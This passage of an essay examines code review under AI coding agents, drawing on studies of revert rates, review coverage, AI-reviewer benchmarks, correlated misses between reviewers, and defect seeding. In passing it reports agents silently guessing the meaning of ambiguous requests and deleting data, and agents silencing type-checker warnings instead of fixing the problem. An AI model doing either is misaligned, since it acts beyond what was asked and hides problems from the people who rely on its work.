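If less scrutiny had let many more defects through, the company should have had to undo or repair more of its changes. He and colleagues looked for signs of more reversals or repairs and found none.

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise when individual developers started using AI. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all changes.

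To look for repairs, the researchers checked whether the author of a merged change opened a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week. Authors did so about five percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes. But they also opened new features almost five points more often, which a defect in the earlier change would not cause. People who used AI were more active overall. The researchers put the remaining difference at 0.3 percentage points after one week and 0.6 after two, and both could easily be due to chance.

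*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which compared five coding agents on public projects, also found that the expected build-up of poor code had not appeared on its measures during the period it covered. The agents differed considerably, though. Compared with the same baseline, the odds of a revert were half as high for the best agent and 1.31 times as high for the worst. A company's experience may therefore depend on which agent it uses and what work it gives that agent.

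All this is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that the number of escaped defects stayed the same, because both measures miss many defects. A team that finds a defect can write a fix and leave the original change in place, and agents make fixes easy to write. At He's company, bug-fix changes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for changes overall. The researchers had no records of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether the fixes were for old defects or new ones. Part of the increase may also come from AI tools writing titles that are easier to recognise as bug fixes.

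The check for follow-up fixes covers only repairs by the same author within 14 days. A checkout crash, as in the coupon example, might well show up in that time. But the online shop's delivery-fee defect could go unreported for months, and a different programmer might then fix it. The researchers also had no data on outages.

### How many defects might escape

A hypothetical example shows how revert rates could stay flat while many more defects escape. Suppose one change in ten contains a defect, and human reviewers find half of the defects in changes that get a substantive review and none in the others. The example ignores tests and AI reviewers. Only the growth in volume and the shares of substantive reviews come from He's company.

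At first there are 1,000 changes with 100 defects. Reviewers comment on 39% of the changes, which contain 39 of the defects, and find half of those, or 19.5, so 80.5 escape. Later there are 3,100 changes with 310 defects. Reviewers comment on 21% of the changes, which contain about 65 defects, and again find about half, or 33, so about 277 escape.

Most of this increase comes from volume. If reviewers had still commented on 39% of the changes, about 250 defects would have escaped. The fall to 21% adds only about 28 more.

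Escaped defects per 100 changes rise from about 8 to 9, an increase of 11%. A company that tracks reverts as a share of its changes might not notice an increase that small, especially if few defects lead to a revert. Its customers would still get more than three times as many new defects, along with more new features.

A different detection rate doesn't alter this much:

| Defects found in substantive reviews | Escaped at first, out of 100 | Escaped later, out of 310 |
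|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88 | 290 |
| 50% | 80.5 | 277 |
| 70% | 73 | 264 |
| 100% | 61 | 245 |

Reviewers who found every defect in the changes they commented on would still miss 245 defects, because they comment on so few changes. When coverage falls, the number of escaped defects also rises by a larger factor for better reviewers. It rises 3.3 times with a detection rate of 30% and 4 times with perfect detection.

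The least realistic assumption is that defects are spread evenly. Riskier changes may get more comments because they are harder to understand, or because reviewers take more care with code that handles payments. A reviewer who finds a defect will usually write a comment, which is enough for the review to count as substantive. In all these cases, the changes with comments contain more than their share of the defects.

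Reviewers could make up for some of the lost coverage by getting better at choosing what to read. Suppose defects were spread evenly at first, but under pressure reviewers chose better, so that the changes they commented on became about 2.4 times as likely to contain a defect as the rest. The share of defects that escaped would then stay at 80.5%, but with 310 defects to find, about 250 would still escape. To keep the number of escaped defects at 80.5 without reviewers choosing better, the company would need fewer than three defects per 100 changes, instead of ten.

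### Evidence from 655 firms

He's company was unusually keen on AI, so its experience may not be typical. The best evidence on a wider range of firms comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University. They used data from Jellyfish, whose software helps managers track engineering work, to compare firms before and after they adopted AI tools, again making use of differences in when firms adopted them.

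Press reports of the results differ because the paper has gone through several versions. Jellyfish announced a preliminary version covering 500 companies and 100,000 engineers. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reported the findings in October 2026, when the paper covered more than 700 firms. According to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), the November revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

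| After firms adopted coding agents | October report | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Changes submitted | +23% | +35.7% |
| Waiting time | +49% (to merge) | +56.1% (to approval) |
| Comments per change | +35% | +38.6% |
| Completed tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

Both versions describe firms that produced much more code, took longer to review it and completed few additional tasks. In the November version, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review then took 58.5% longer. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

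Woodruff, who writes a newsletter about keeping software simple, had argued days earlier that most teams respond to extra volume by approving changes without really reading them. He withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He now thinks reviewers at the typical firm read changes more carefully and sent poor code back, so he sees the bottleneck as a sign that the safeguard works. Infobae reported that the share of changes human reviewers returned for corrections almost doubled, which gives his view some support.

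The longer reviews are less convincing evidence of closer reading, because a review can stay open for three days while the reviewer works on something else. The increase in comments is also hard to interpret, since AI wrote 23% of review comments in the version Infobae described. If the 35% increase includes those comments, and AI wrote none before, human comments per change rose by only about 4%.

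Chen and Stratton's estimates of how people divided their work are more informative. After firms adopted agents, labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The amount of code rose by 44%, so reviewers put in about as much work per line as before. Firms seem to have kept up by moving people from writing code to reviewing it.

This does not necessarily contradict the findings from He's company. A firm with 36% more changes can ask its programmers to spend more of the week on review, but a firm with three times as many changes would find that much harder. The two studies also measure different things. The work put into review could keep pace with the code even while a growing share of changes got no human comment, if reviewers concentrated on the difficult changes.

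It is encouraging that bug reports did not increase, but there are reservations, which Woodruff shares. Firms that pay to analyse their engineering work may be better run than most, and bug reports are a poor guide to outages, which the paper does not measure. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed mentioned outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the engineer's company required senior approval for such code. Other economists have not yet reviewed the paper.

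Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) similarly found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that human bottlenecks weaken AI's effect on the amount of software that people release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, so more AI is a poor replacement for the people later in the process. If AI became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, firms would use only about 2.5% more of it for each unit of human effort.

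### Who can do the extra reviewing

Hiring more reviewers would help only slowly. In Chen and Stratton's data, someone already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews. Czerwonka's figures from Microsoft suggest that new employees have to learn the code before they can help much with reviewing it. A firm that lets more changes through unread also gives its programmers fewer chances to learn the code, so it may later have fewer people qualified to review it.

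At He's company, the average developer changed 5,246 lines a month before the target was announced and 12,505 in April 2026. At about 300 lines an hour, the limit cited in the Entropic Thoughts post, reading one developer's monthly output would take more than 17 hours before the announcement and almost 42 in April 2026. If developers shared the reading equally over 20 working days, each one's daily reading would rise from about 50 minutes to just over two hours.

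These totals are probably too high, because they include deleted lines, tests and automatically generated files, many of which need little attention. But whatever the right total is, it has grown 2.4 times, with no increase in the hours each of the company's developers has in a day.

The software company Assembled ran into the same limit. Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, writes that engineers there felt much faster with agents and submitted more changes, but merged only slightly more. The median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16, and some engineers had dozens of changes waiting. In response, Assembled built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes. Wang calls the early results very promising, but he is the company's chief technology officer.

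Chen and Stratton's projections help explain why firms find this response attractive. According to Woodruff, they project that software output will grow by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding has. A five-year forecast is speculative, but Woodruff is right that this one gives managers a reason to want faster approvals, and that they can get them by improving review or by doing less of it.

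### What developers say they read

LeadDev's survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders suggests that most organisations still use human review. Kerner reports that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. The survey's sponsor, an AI review vendor, had no obvious reason to want this result, since it benefits if people think human reviewers are overwhelmed. The result is also compatible with the records from He's company, where someone could truthfully have answered "most" to the same question.

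The respondents were less confident about how well reviewers understand what they approve. 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. The coupon change would pass both checks. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. These answers suit the sponsor's interests better, but they also match what programmers at Microsoft said about unfamiliar code long before AI agents existed.

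The third condition is therefore in doubt even at companies where a human approves most changes. At He's company it had failed by April 2026 on any ordinary meaning of "really read", since about a third of changes had no human review and only a fifth had a human comment. But most changes had no human comment even before the increase, so agents made an existing weakness worse. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data seem to have coped better, but with slower reviews and less time for writing code. Only 22% of respondents to LeadDev's survey said their organisations track escaped defects, so many other organisations have no way of knowing how they are doing.

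## AI reviewers and whether their misses are independent

By April 2026, AI tools were reviewing about 84% of changes at He's company, while only about a fifth received a human comment. A company that reviews code this way is relying on the fourth condition, that whatever replaces human reading misses different defects. To test that condition, we need to know how many defects AI reviewers find, and whether they miss the same ones as people and other AI tools.

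### How an AI reviewer works

When a developer submits a change, the review tool sends a language model the edited lines, the developer's description and some instructions. All but the simplest tools also let the model open more files, search the project and run commands.

The difference matters for the coupon change, because the function that can return `None` is in a file the author didn't edit. A model that receives only the edited lines can at best guess at a problem. One that can also open files and run code can read `find_coupon`, call the new function with an expired coupon code and confirm that it crashes.

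*SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 350 pull requests and varied how much of the surrounding code they received. Adding file contents made the models worse at finding problems that depend on context, apparently because the extra text diluted their attention.

The model then drafts comments on particular lines, often with replacement code that the author can accept with a click. Some tools filter these drafts. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a design in which the model criticises and revises its own review before showing it to anyone. With all four models tested, this step increased both the number of known defects found and the share of useful comments.

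Finally, the organisation decides whether the tool only comments or also gives a verdict that allows or blocks the merge. Assembled and Meta both let their systems approve some lower-risk changes without a human reviewer.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) is the newest test of AI reviewers' verdicts. Three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, reviewed the same 90 changes, which coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. For each change, the reviewer got the bug report and a copy of the project that included the change. It could read files and run its own tests, but it had no internet access. The reviewers were told to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

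All 90 changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR used. Shen and colleagues classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct after running stricter tests and checking each label. They ran each model at three levels of "effort", a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

| Model | Wrong changes accepted (low / medium / high effort) | Correct changes rejected (low / medium / high effort) |
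|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

The best setting let through 45% of the wrong changes. It rejected the change and named the defect in only 40% of cases, because some of its rejections were for other reasons.

AI reviewers can also approve changes without first reasoning about them. At low effort, Opus skipped its reasoning step in 18 of 90 reviews and accepted the change in all 18, including six changes that were wrong.

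The labels are open to dispute. A language model that checked the 55 wrong changes judged that the bug report might not require the behaviour the stricter test demanded in 32 cases, and that it clearly required that behaviour in only six. Opus at medium or high effort accepted only one of those six, which is encouraging, but six changes are too few for a reliable rate. The researchers registered only the Opus part of the plan in advance, and two of the three work for Trust My Bot, whose product relies on AI review.

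In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the model's comments described the defect. The model may have accepted these changes because the bug reports didn't require the behaviour in question. A developer who reads only the verdict would not learn of the defect.

Because most changes are correct, even a 6% false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are wrong. At its medium-effort rates, Opus would reject about 53 of the wrong changes and 51 of the 900 correct ones, so almost half of its rejections would be false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models often judge correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. Shen's reviewers may have done better because they could run the code and had instructions to ignore minor complaints. Most of their false alarms pointed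 to a real flaw that the project's official fix also had.

Pereira and colleagues tested AI reviewers on the harder task of finding a defect without a bug report that describes what the change should do. They started with known bugs in open-source Python projects and traced the faulty lines back to the changes that had introduced them, much as SZZ does. They gave the reviewers 174 of those changes, each with one known defect. The best systems, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects. They found 46% and 49% of the most severe defects, compared with about a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

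Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the defects, though 78% of its comments were useful. As with human reviewers, you can't judge how many defects it missed from the quality of its comments. The researchers scored the results with language models, which differed in strictness. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the one-third figure may already be too low.

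Older studies are even less useful as a guide to today's tools. As recently as 2025, Mhatre, Nader and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* that models were good at spotting beginners' mistakes in short snippets but weaker on production code and complex security flaws.

Together, the two 2026 benchmarks suggest that a good AI reviewer misses around 60% of functional defects if it has to say what is wrong. That is somewhat worse than the code readers did in Basili and Selby's experiment, but the comparison is loose because the defects in Shen's benchmark had already got past a set of tests, and those in Pereira's had got past whatever checks the projects made before merging.

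### Comments that authors don't adopt

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 GitHub projects. More than 95% of the AI comments were about code improvements or defects. People also asked questions to understand the change, and these questions made up 31% of their comments on human-written code.

Code authors adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5% of the human reviewers'. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if a later edit moved the line closer to the suggested code and survived into the merged version.

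The adoption rate measures how often developers acted on the AI reviewer's suggestions, not how often the suggestions were right. In a sample of 383 AI suggestions that developers had not adopted, 28.7% were incorrect. In another 24%, the developer had fixed the code in a different way, so the comment probably pointed to something worth fixing. Others were unnecessary, conflicted with the developer's preferences or would have to wait.

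Suppose an AI reviewer suggests that the coupon function return the full price when there is no coupon. If the author instead makes the checkout reject expired codes before calling the function, she has fixed the defect, but the suggestion counts as not adopted. She might also accept a bad suggestion, such as adding `if coupon is None: return 0`, which would stop the crash but give the customer the goods for free.

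The percentages also leave out how many suggestions each group made. AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so authors adopted roughly 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. Of those adopted suggestions, about 5,500 from AI and 330 from people were about defects. These counts overstate the AI reviewers' advantage, because people often describe a defect without writing replacement code, and the researchers chose projects that used AI review heavily. Even so, authors found thousands of AI suggestions about defects worth using.

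AI reviewers leave many unwanted comments. About 85% of the conversations they started got no reply, and a developer who has learned to skip these comments may skip the one about `None`.

### When two reviewers miss the same defect

Suppose one reviewer misses a fraction *a* of all defects and another misses a fraction *b*. The fraction that gets past both is:

ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

The first part, *ab*, is the chance that both reviewers miss a defect if their misses are unrelated. The second part adds the overlap, which depends on *r*, the correlation between their misses. This correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and rises the more the reviewers tend to miss the same defects.

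Suppose the AI reviewer misses 60% of defects and the human reviewer misses 50%, in line with the evidence so far. The human alone would let 50 of every 100 defects through.

| Correlation between misses | Defects that get past both | Extra defects the AI reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.82 | 50 | 0 |

The correlation in this example can't exceed about 0.82, the point at which the AI reviewer misses every defect the human misses. The AI reviewer's own detection rate is 40% in every row, so a vendor could truthfully quote that figure to a customer for whom the tool adds almost nothing.

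Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have nothing in common. Suppose 50 defects are easy and 50 are hard, and each of two reviewers misses 20% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, or 50 overall. If their misses are independent within each group, two easy defects and 32 hard ones get past both reviewers on average, for a total of 34. If their misses were uncorrelated across all 100 defects, the total would be 25.

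Reviewers may also share a gap in their information, for example if they all rely on the same incorrect prompt. Another reason language models can fail together is that they learn from much of the same text.

### Two models instead of one

Shen and colleagues report enough detail to calculate the correlation between two of their AI reviewers' misses. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their misses were unrelated, about 13 wrong changes would have been accepted by both, but the actual number was 21, which gives a correlation of about 0.57. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 34 wrong changes instead of the 29 that Opus stopped alone, but it would also have rejected at least four correct changes instead of two.

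Those two models come from the same company. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared models from different companies. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. In a new conversation, Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models missed 65, which gives a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses.

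In Song's main comparison, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 43%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52%, and the difference between 52% and 57% could be due to chance. Much of the benefit of mixing models may therefore have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Only a third of the material was code, and nobody checked by hand whether the scoring program had matched the reviewers' findings to the right errors.

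The lower correlation fits the idea that models from different companies have more varied blind spots, but the two experiments used different tasks. Outside code review, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

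Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but correct models were sometimes outvoted. A company could let a single objection block a change, which would make better use of the model that is right, but every added reviewer would then add its own false alarms.

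### Models that review their own code

Judging by the LeadDev survey, many organisations rely on agents to review their own code. Zhong's team found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the same agent wrote and reviewed the code.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then reviewed their own solutions and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code. It had to return either the original program or a corrected version, and the researchers checked the returned program with hidden tests.

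| Author | Wrong solutions at first | Repaired by Claude | Repaired by GPT-5.5 | Correct solutions that Claude broke | Correct solutions that GPT-5.5 broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 26 | 21 | 5 | 6 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 wrong solutions, so self-review has some value, but Claude repaired 26 of them. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it was no better than Claude at repairing the wrong ones, and it broke 13 correct ones, which cut the pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%. A reviewer from another company therefore helped only when it was better at programming. The damage would probably be smaller in ordinary review, where the author can reject a bad suggestion and tests can catch it.

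Whether a model reviews its code in a new conversation also matters. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code and rate how likely it was to be correct. The models rated a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one 99% of the time when they saw their code in a new conversation, 92% when they rated it later in the same conversation, and 89% when they wrote and rated it in a single reply. They were especially likely to overrate their own incorrect code.

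Telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect. The near-perfect score in a new conversation was for distinguishing code that passes ordinary tests from code that fails them. Shen's task was harder because every change had already passed such tests. Song found no clear benefit from a new conversation, although his two conditions also differed in whether the model could see the original request. Starting a new conversation takes almost no effort, so a team that uses one model to write and review code might as well do it.

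However, a new conversation doesn't give the model new knowledge. If it wrote the function on the assumption that `find_coupon` always returns a coupon, it may well repeat that assumption in review unless it opens the file.

### How AI comments affect human reviewers

The formula treats *r* as a fixed property of two reviewers, but a person who has just read the AI reviewer's comments is no longer working independently. The comments may help them find defects they would have missed, or distract them from defects they would have found.

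In 2024, Tufano and colleagues tested AI-written reviews with expert developers. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the reviews redirected the developers' attention. The developers found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones, and they did not save time or feel more confident. Spadini's team could not rule out a similar distraction from human comments.

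Today's AI reviewers are better than those of 2024, so they may direct people to more serious defects. But a more reliable tool also gives people more reason to stop looking for defects themselves. In the developer survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of respondents often worried that overreliance on AI was making reviews shallower. They had found helpful ways to deal with the other severe problems of using AI for review, such as inaccurate comments, but not with this one.

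Concern that reviews have become shallower is not evidence that they have. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the effects of AI-written changes on reviewers that researchers still need to study. As a precaution, teams could hide the AI reviewer's comments until the human reviewer has finished a first reading. This would make the two readings more independent, though people would sometimes report defects that the tool had already found. None of these studies tests whether this approach catches more defects.

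No one has directly measured the correlation between human and AI misses either, but Pereira's benchmark offers some indirect evidence. The projects had merged every change in it, so anyone who reviewed those changes had missed the defects, yet the best AI reviewers found about a third of them. People and models therefore don't miss exactly the same things. But the researchers had removed defects that a language model classified as undetectable from the code, which may favour AI reviewers. These well-known bugs may also have been in some of the models' training data. In Shen's study, Opus could reproduce two-thirds of the new lines in the official fixes from the bug reports alone.

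### Weighing the case for AI reviewers

The best argument for AI reviewers is that they can read every change. In the earlier example based on He's company, 310 defects arrived and about 277 escaped, 245 of them in changes that no person had commented on. Suppose an AI reviewer reads 84% of all changes and finds 40% of the defects in them, and authors fix whatever it finds. If its misses are unrelated to people's misses, about 184 defects escape. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, about 191 escape.

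How closely the AI reviewer's misses correlate with human misses makes little difference here, because people read so few of the changes. The AI reviewer's detection rate matters far more, and a blind spot shared with the coding agent could lower it. If the reviewer finds only 20% of the defects because it makes the same assumptions as the agent, about 231 escape.

By the same arithmetic, if the company stopped human review and the AI reviewer still found 40% of defects, about 206 would escape, only 15 to 22 more than with both. That would be a poor reason to stop, because a misaligned button counts the same as a failed checkout in this example, and people may be choosing the riskiest changes to read. But if the assumptions are roughly right, a company whose human reviewers comment on a fifth of its changes gets more of its protection from the AI reviewer than from them.

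AI reviewers also don't get tired, so they need not give the nineteenth file less attention than the first. They do have other limits, as the results on extra context and skipped reasoning show. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews, none of the verdicts changed, so running the same reviewer again may add little.

Cost is a smaller obstacle with AI reviewers than with human ones. Opus's medium-effort reviews cost about nine cents each, and Haiku's high-effort reviews less than one cent, so a company could afford several on every change. The time people spend on false alarms would probably cost more than the reviews.

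Newer models should find more defects, but Kim's results suggest that their remaining mistakes may also become more alike. Even so, fewer defects can easily get past a pair of newer reviewers. If two reviewers each miss 60% of defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 43% of defects get past both. If their successors each miss 30% and the correlation doubles to 0.6, that falls to 22%. A company that assumed the successors' misses were independent would multiply the two miss rates and expect only 9%, less than half the actual figure.

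On this evidence, the fourth condition holds only in part. AI reviewers catch some defects that people and other models miss, which makes them worth using, especially on changes that nobody would otherwise read. But every correlation we can calculate from these experiments is well above zero, and all of them are between models. Until somebody measures how often an AI reviewer and the people who work alongside it miss the same defects, a company can't tell how much protection a second approval adds.

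## Measuring review and adding other safeguards

An organisation can't work out from published figures how many defects its own reviewers find, because detection rates vary too widely. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) collected results for formal inspections and found rates from 8.5% to 92.7%, with a median of 30%. An organisation can roughly estimate its own rate by planting defects, or by comparing what two reviewers find in the same code.

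### Planting defects

Seeding means putting known defects into changes and counting how many reviewers find. Suppose the online shop plants 20 defects over a few months and its reviewers find eight, a detection rate of 40%. With so few defects, luck has a large effect, so the 95% interval (roughly the range of true rates that fit the result) is wide, from 22% to 61%. The shop can conclude only that its reviewers probably miss at least four in ten planted defects. If they found 80 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 33% and 47%.

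*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, used a method that companies could copy to test their reviewers. It used 30 changes to copies of open-source projects, each adding a small, plausible feature in the project's own style. Twenty-five contained planted defects and five were clean. Including clean changes lets a company measure how often its reviewers raise false alarms. For each defect, the researchers wrote an automatic check before submitting the change, and confirmed that it found the defect in the new version of the code but not in the old one. A company should also decide beforehand what counts as finding a defect. Otherwise, the scorer can count a vague comment such as "is this right?" as a success or a failure, depending on the result they want.

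The choice of defects affects the result too. Braz's participants found a familiar security flaw much more often than an unfamiliar one, and a programmer who invents defects may choose obvious ones. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) argues that documented defects from a project's history make a more realistic test. The shop could put last year's customer-reported bugs into similar new code. Reviewers have already missed those bugs once, though, so the detection rate would probably be lower than for defects in general.

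Reviewers will read more carefully if they know that a change is a test. The team can tell them that it plants defects, but not when. Approving a planted defect without reading the code counts as a miss, so the result reflects both how much of the code reviewers read and how well they spot defects in it.

Planted defects must never reach customers, so the shop has to remove each one before the change is merged. Someone other than the reviewer should keep a list of them, and the review tool should block any change that contains a listed defect, even after approval. The automatic check can also keep the block in place until the defect is gone.

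Seeding defects can also show whether an AI reviewer and a team's human reviewers miss the same ones. Suppose both review the same code, which contains 20 planted defects, and each misses 12. If their misses are unrelated, about seven defects should get past both. If 11 get past both, the AI reviewer has caught only one defect that the people missed.

### Estimating from two reviewers

A company can also estimate the number of defects without planting any. Suppose two people review the same code separately. The first finds 12 defects, the second finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that he finds about half of all defects. If his ten are half of the total, there are 20:

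12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different defects, so about four remain.

*Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) credits this formula to the mathematician George Pólya, who proposed it for proofreaders in 1975. Biologists use the same reasoning to count wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Researchers brought the method to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

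The simple formula can be biased when the numbers are small. Chapman's version adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives (13 × 11 / 7) − 1, or about 19.4 defects. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compared six methods in a simulation of two-person inspections and found that Chapman's was the best guide to whether a team should inspect the code again.

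These calculations assume that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, and they usually aren't. In the earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard defects, each reviewer finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 50 in all. On average, 34 defects are on both lists, and 32 of those are easy. The formula gives a total of 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. The reviewers have found 66 between them, so 34 remain, but the formula implies that only about eight do.

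The estimate is too low because easy defects appear on both lists, and the formula treats a large overlap as a sign that the reviewers have found nearly everything. A defect that neither could have found, perhaps because it depends on a file that neither opened, doesn't affect the estimate.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested capture-recapture methods on requirements documents that NASA professionals had read and that contained 15 to 29 known defects. Most estimates were too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four readers. With three readers, one of the better methods typically underestimated the total by 27%. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* (2008), which used student projects with naturally occurring defects, found that estimates were too low after one inspection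 but too high after two.

The two-reviewer formula works especially poorly when the reviewers are two runs of the same AI model. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had coding agents search for bugs in 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025. They compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna searched the same code repeatedly, a second run reported, on average, 57% of what the first had found. Under the formula, that would mean a detection rate of 57%, but each run found only 7.6% of the bugs that the maintainers fixed. The two percentages cover different sets of bugs, because most of the agents' findings were real bugs that nobody had fixed. Even so, agreement between runs is a poor guide to how many important bugs the model misses.

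Other models tended to miss the same bugs as Luna. They found 87% of the maintainers' bugs that all nine Luna runs had found, but only 5% of those that no Luna run had found.

A company should therefore treat the two-reviewer estimate as a minimum. When careful reviewers have few findings in common, many defects probably remain, but a large overlap may mean either that they found nearly everything or that they notice the same things. The reviewers also have to work separately, because if the second sees the first one's comments and doesn't repeat them, the overlap will be smaller and the estimate too high.

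### Agreeing on the specification

Even a perfect reviewer can't tell whether code is right if nobody has decided what it should do. For example, a shop might promise free delivery on orders of 50 dollars or more without deciding whether the total is counted before or after discounts. If a customer uses a ten-dollar coupon on a 55-dollar order, a reviewer could find it reasonable for the code either to charge for delivery or to make it free.

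An agent may guess what an ambiguous request means without telling anyone. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests whether agents ask for clarification, found that when agents can't ask follow-up questions, their most common failure is to assume a likely meaning and write the code. For example, an agent asked to "clean up" some data might delete every incomplete row. Agreeing on the specification before coding can catch such misunderstandings while they are easy to fix.

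Even requirements for safety-critical equipment are commonly ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) examined 64 requirements for a dialysis machine by having a language model translate each one into formal logic several times. For 12 (19%), the translations conflicted. Two requirements gave alarm thresholds for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. This is the same kind of boundary problem as the shop's 50-dollar order. The conflicts disappeared after automated clarification, but consistent translations don't prove that the new wording means what the engineers intended, so someone who knows the machine still has to check it.

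Some evidence links better specifications to fewer bugs. According to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), bug fixes made up 11.8% of saved edits in the projects with the best specifications and 20.4% in those with the worst. Careful teams may write both better specifications and better code, so the specifications may not be the cause.

A typical failure is that nobody updates the specification when the program changes. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) notes that specifications become outdated and are hard to relate to the code. An agent can draft a specification in minutes, but a plausible draft may still leave out an important decision. Teams can also plant defects in specifications to measure how well they catch such gaps. For *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), researchers had an AI agent plant nine defects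 in each of 47 design documents.

### Types and static analysis

A type declaration says what kind of value a function accepts or returns. The programmer who wrote `find_coupon` could have declared that it returns either a coupon or `None`:

```python
def find_coupon(code: str) -> Coupon | None:
```

A type checker, a kind of static analysis tool, could then flag `coupon.amount` in the new function, because `None` has no `amount` attribute. It would catch the defect the reviewer missed, without anyone having to open the older file or remember its contents.

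Static analysis can also enforce a team's own rules. *Fixed or Deleted?* includes defects in which code that handles stored data depends on code for a web page, which the project's rules forbid. A tool can find every such violation once somebody has written the rule down, though it still can't catch the delivery defect.

Type checkers depend on correct declarations. Of the 2,457 bugs in Paina's study, 111 (4.5%) were incorrect type declarations in the parts of a program that other programmers use. An agent or a hurried programmer can also silence a warning instead of fixing the problem, often with a single comment. Reviewers should ask for a reason whenever a change switches off a check.

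### Tests that the agent did not write

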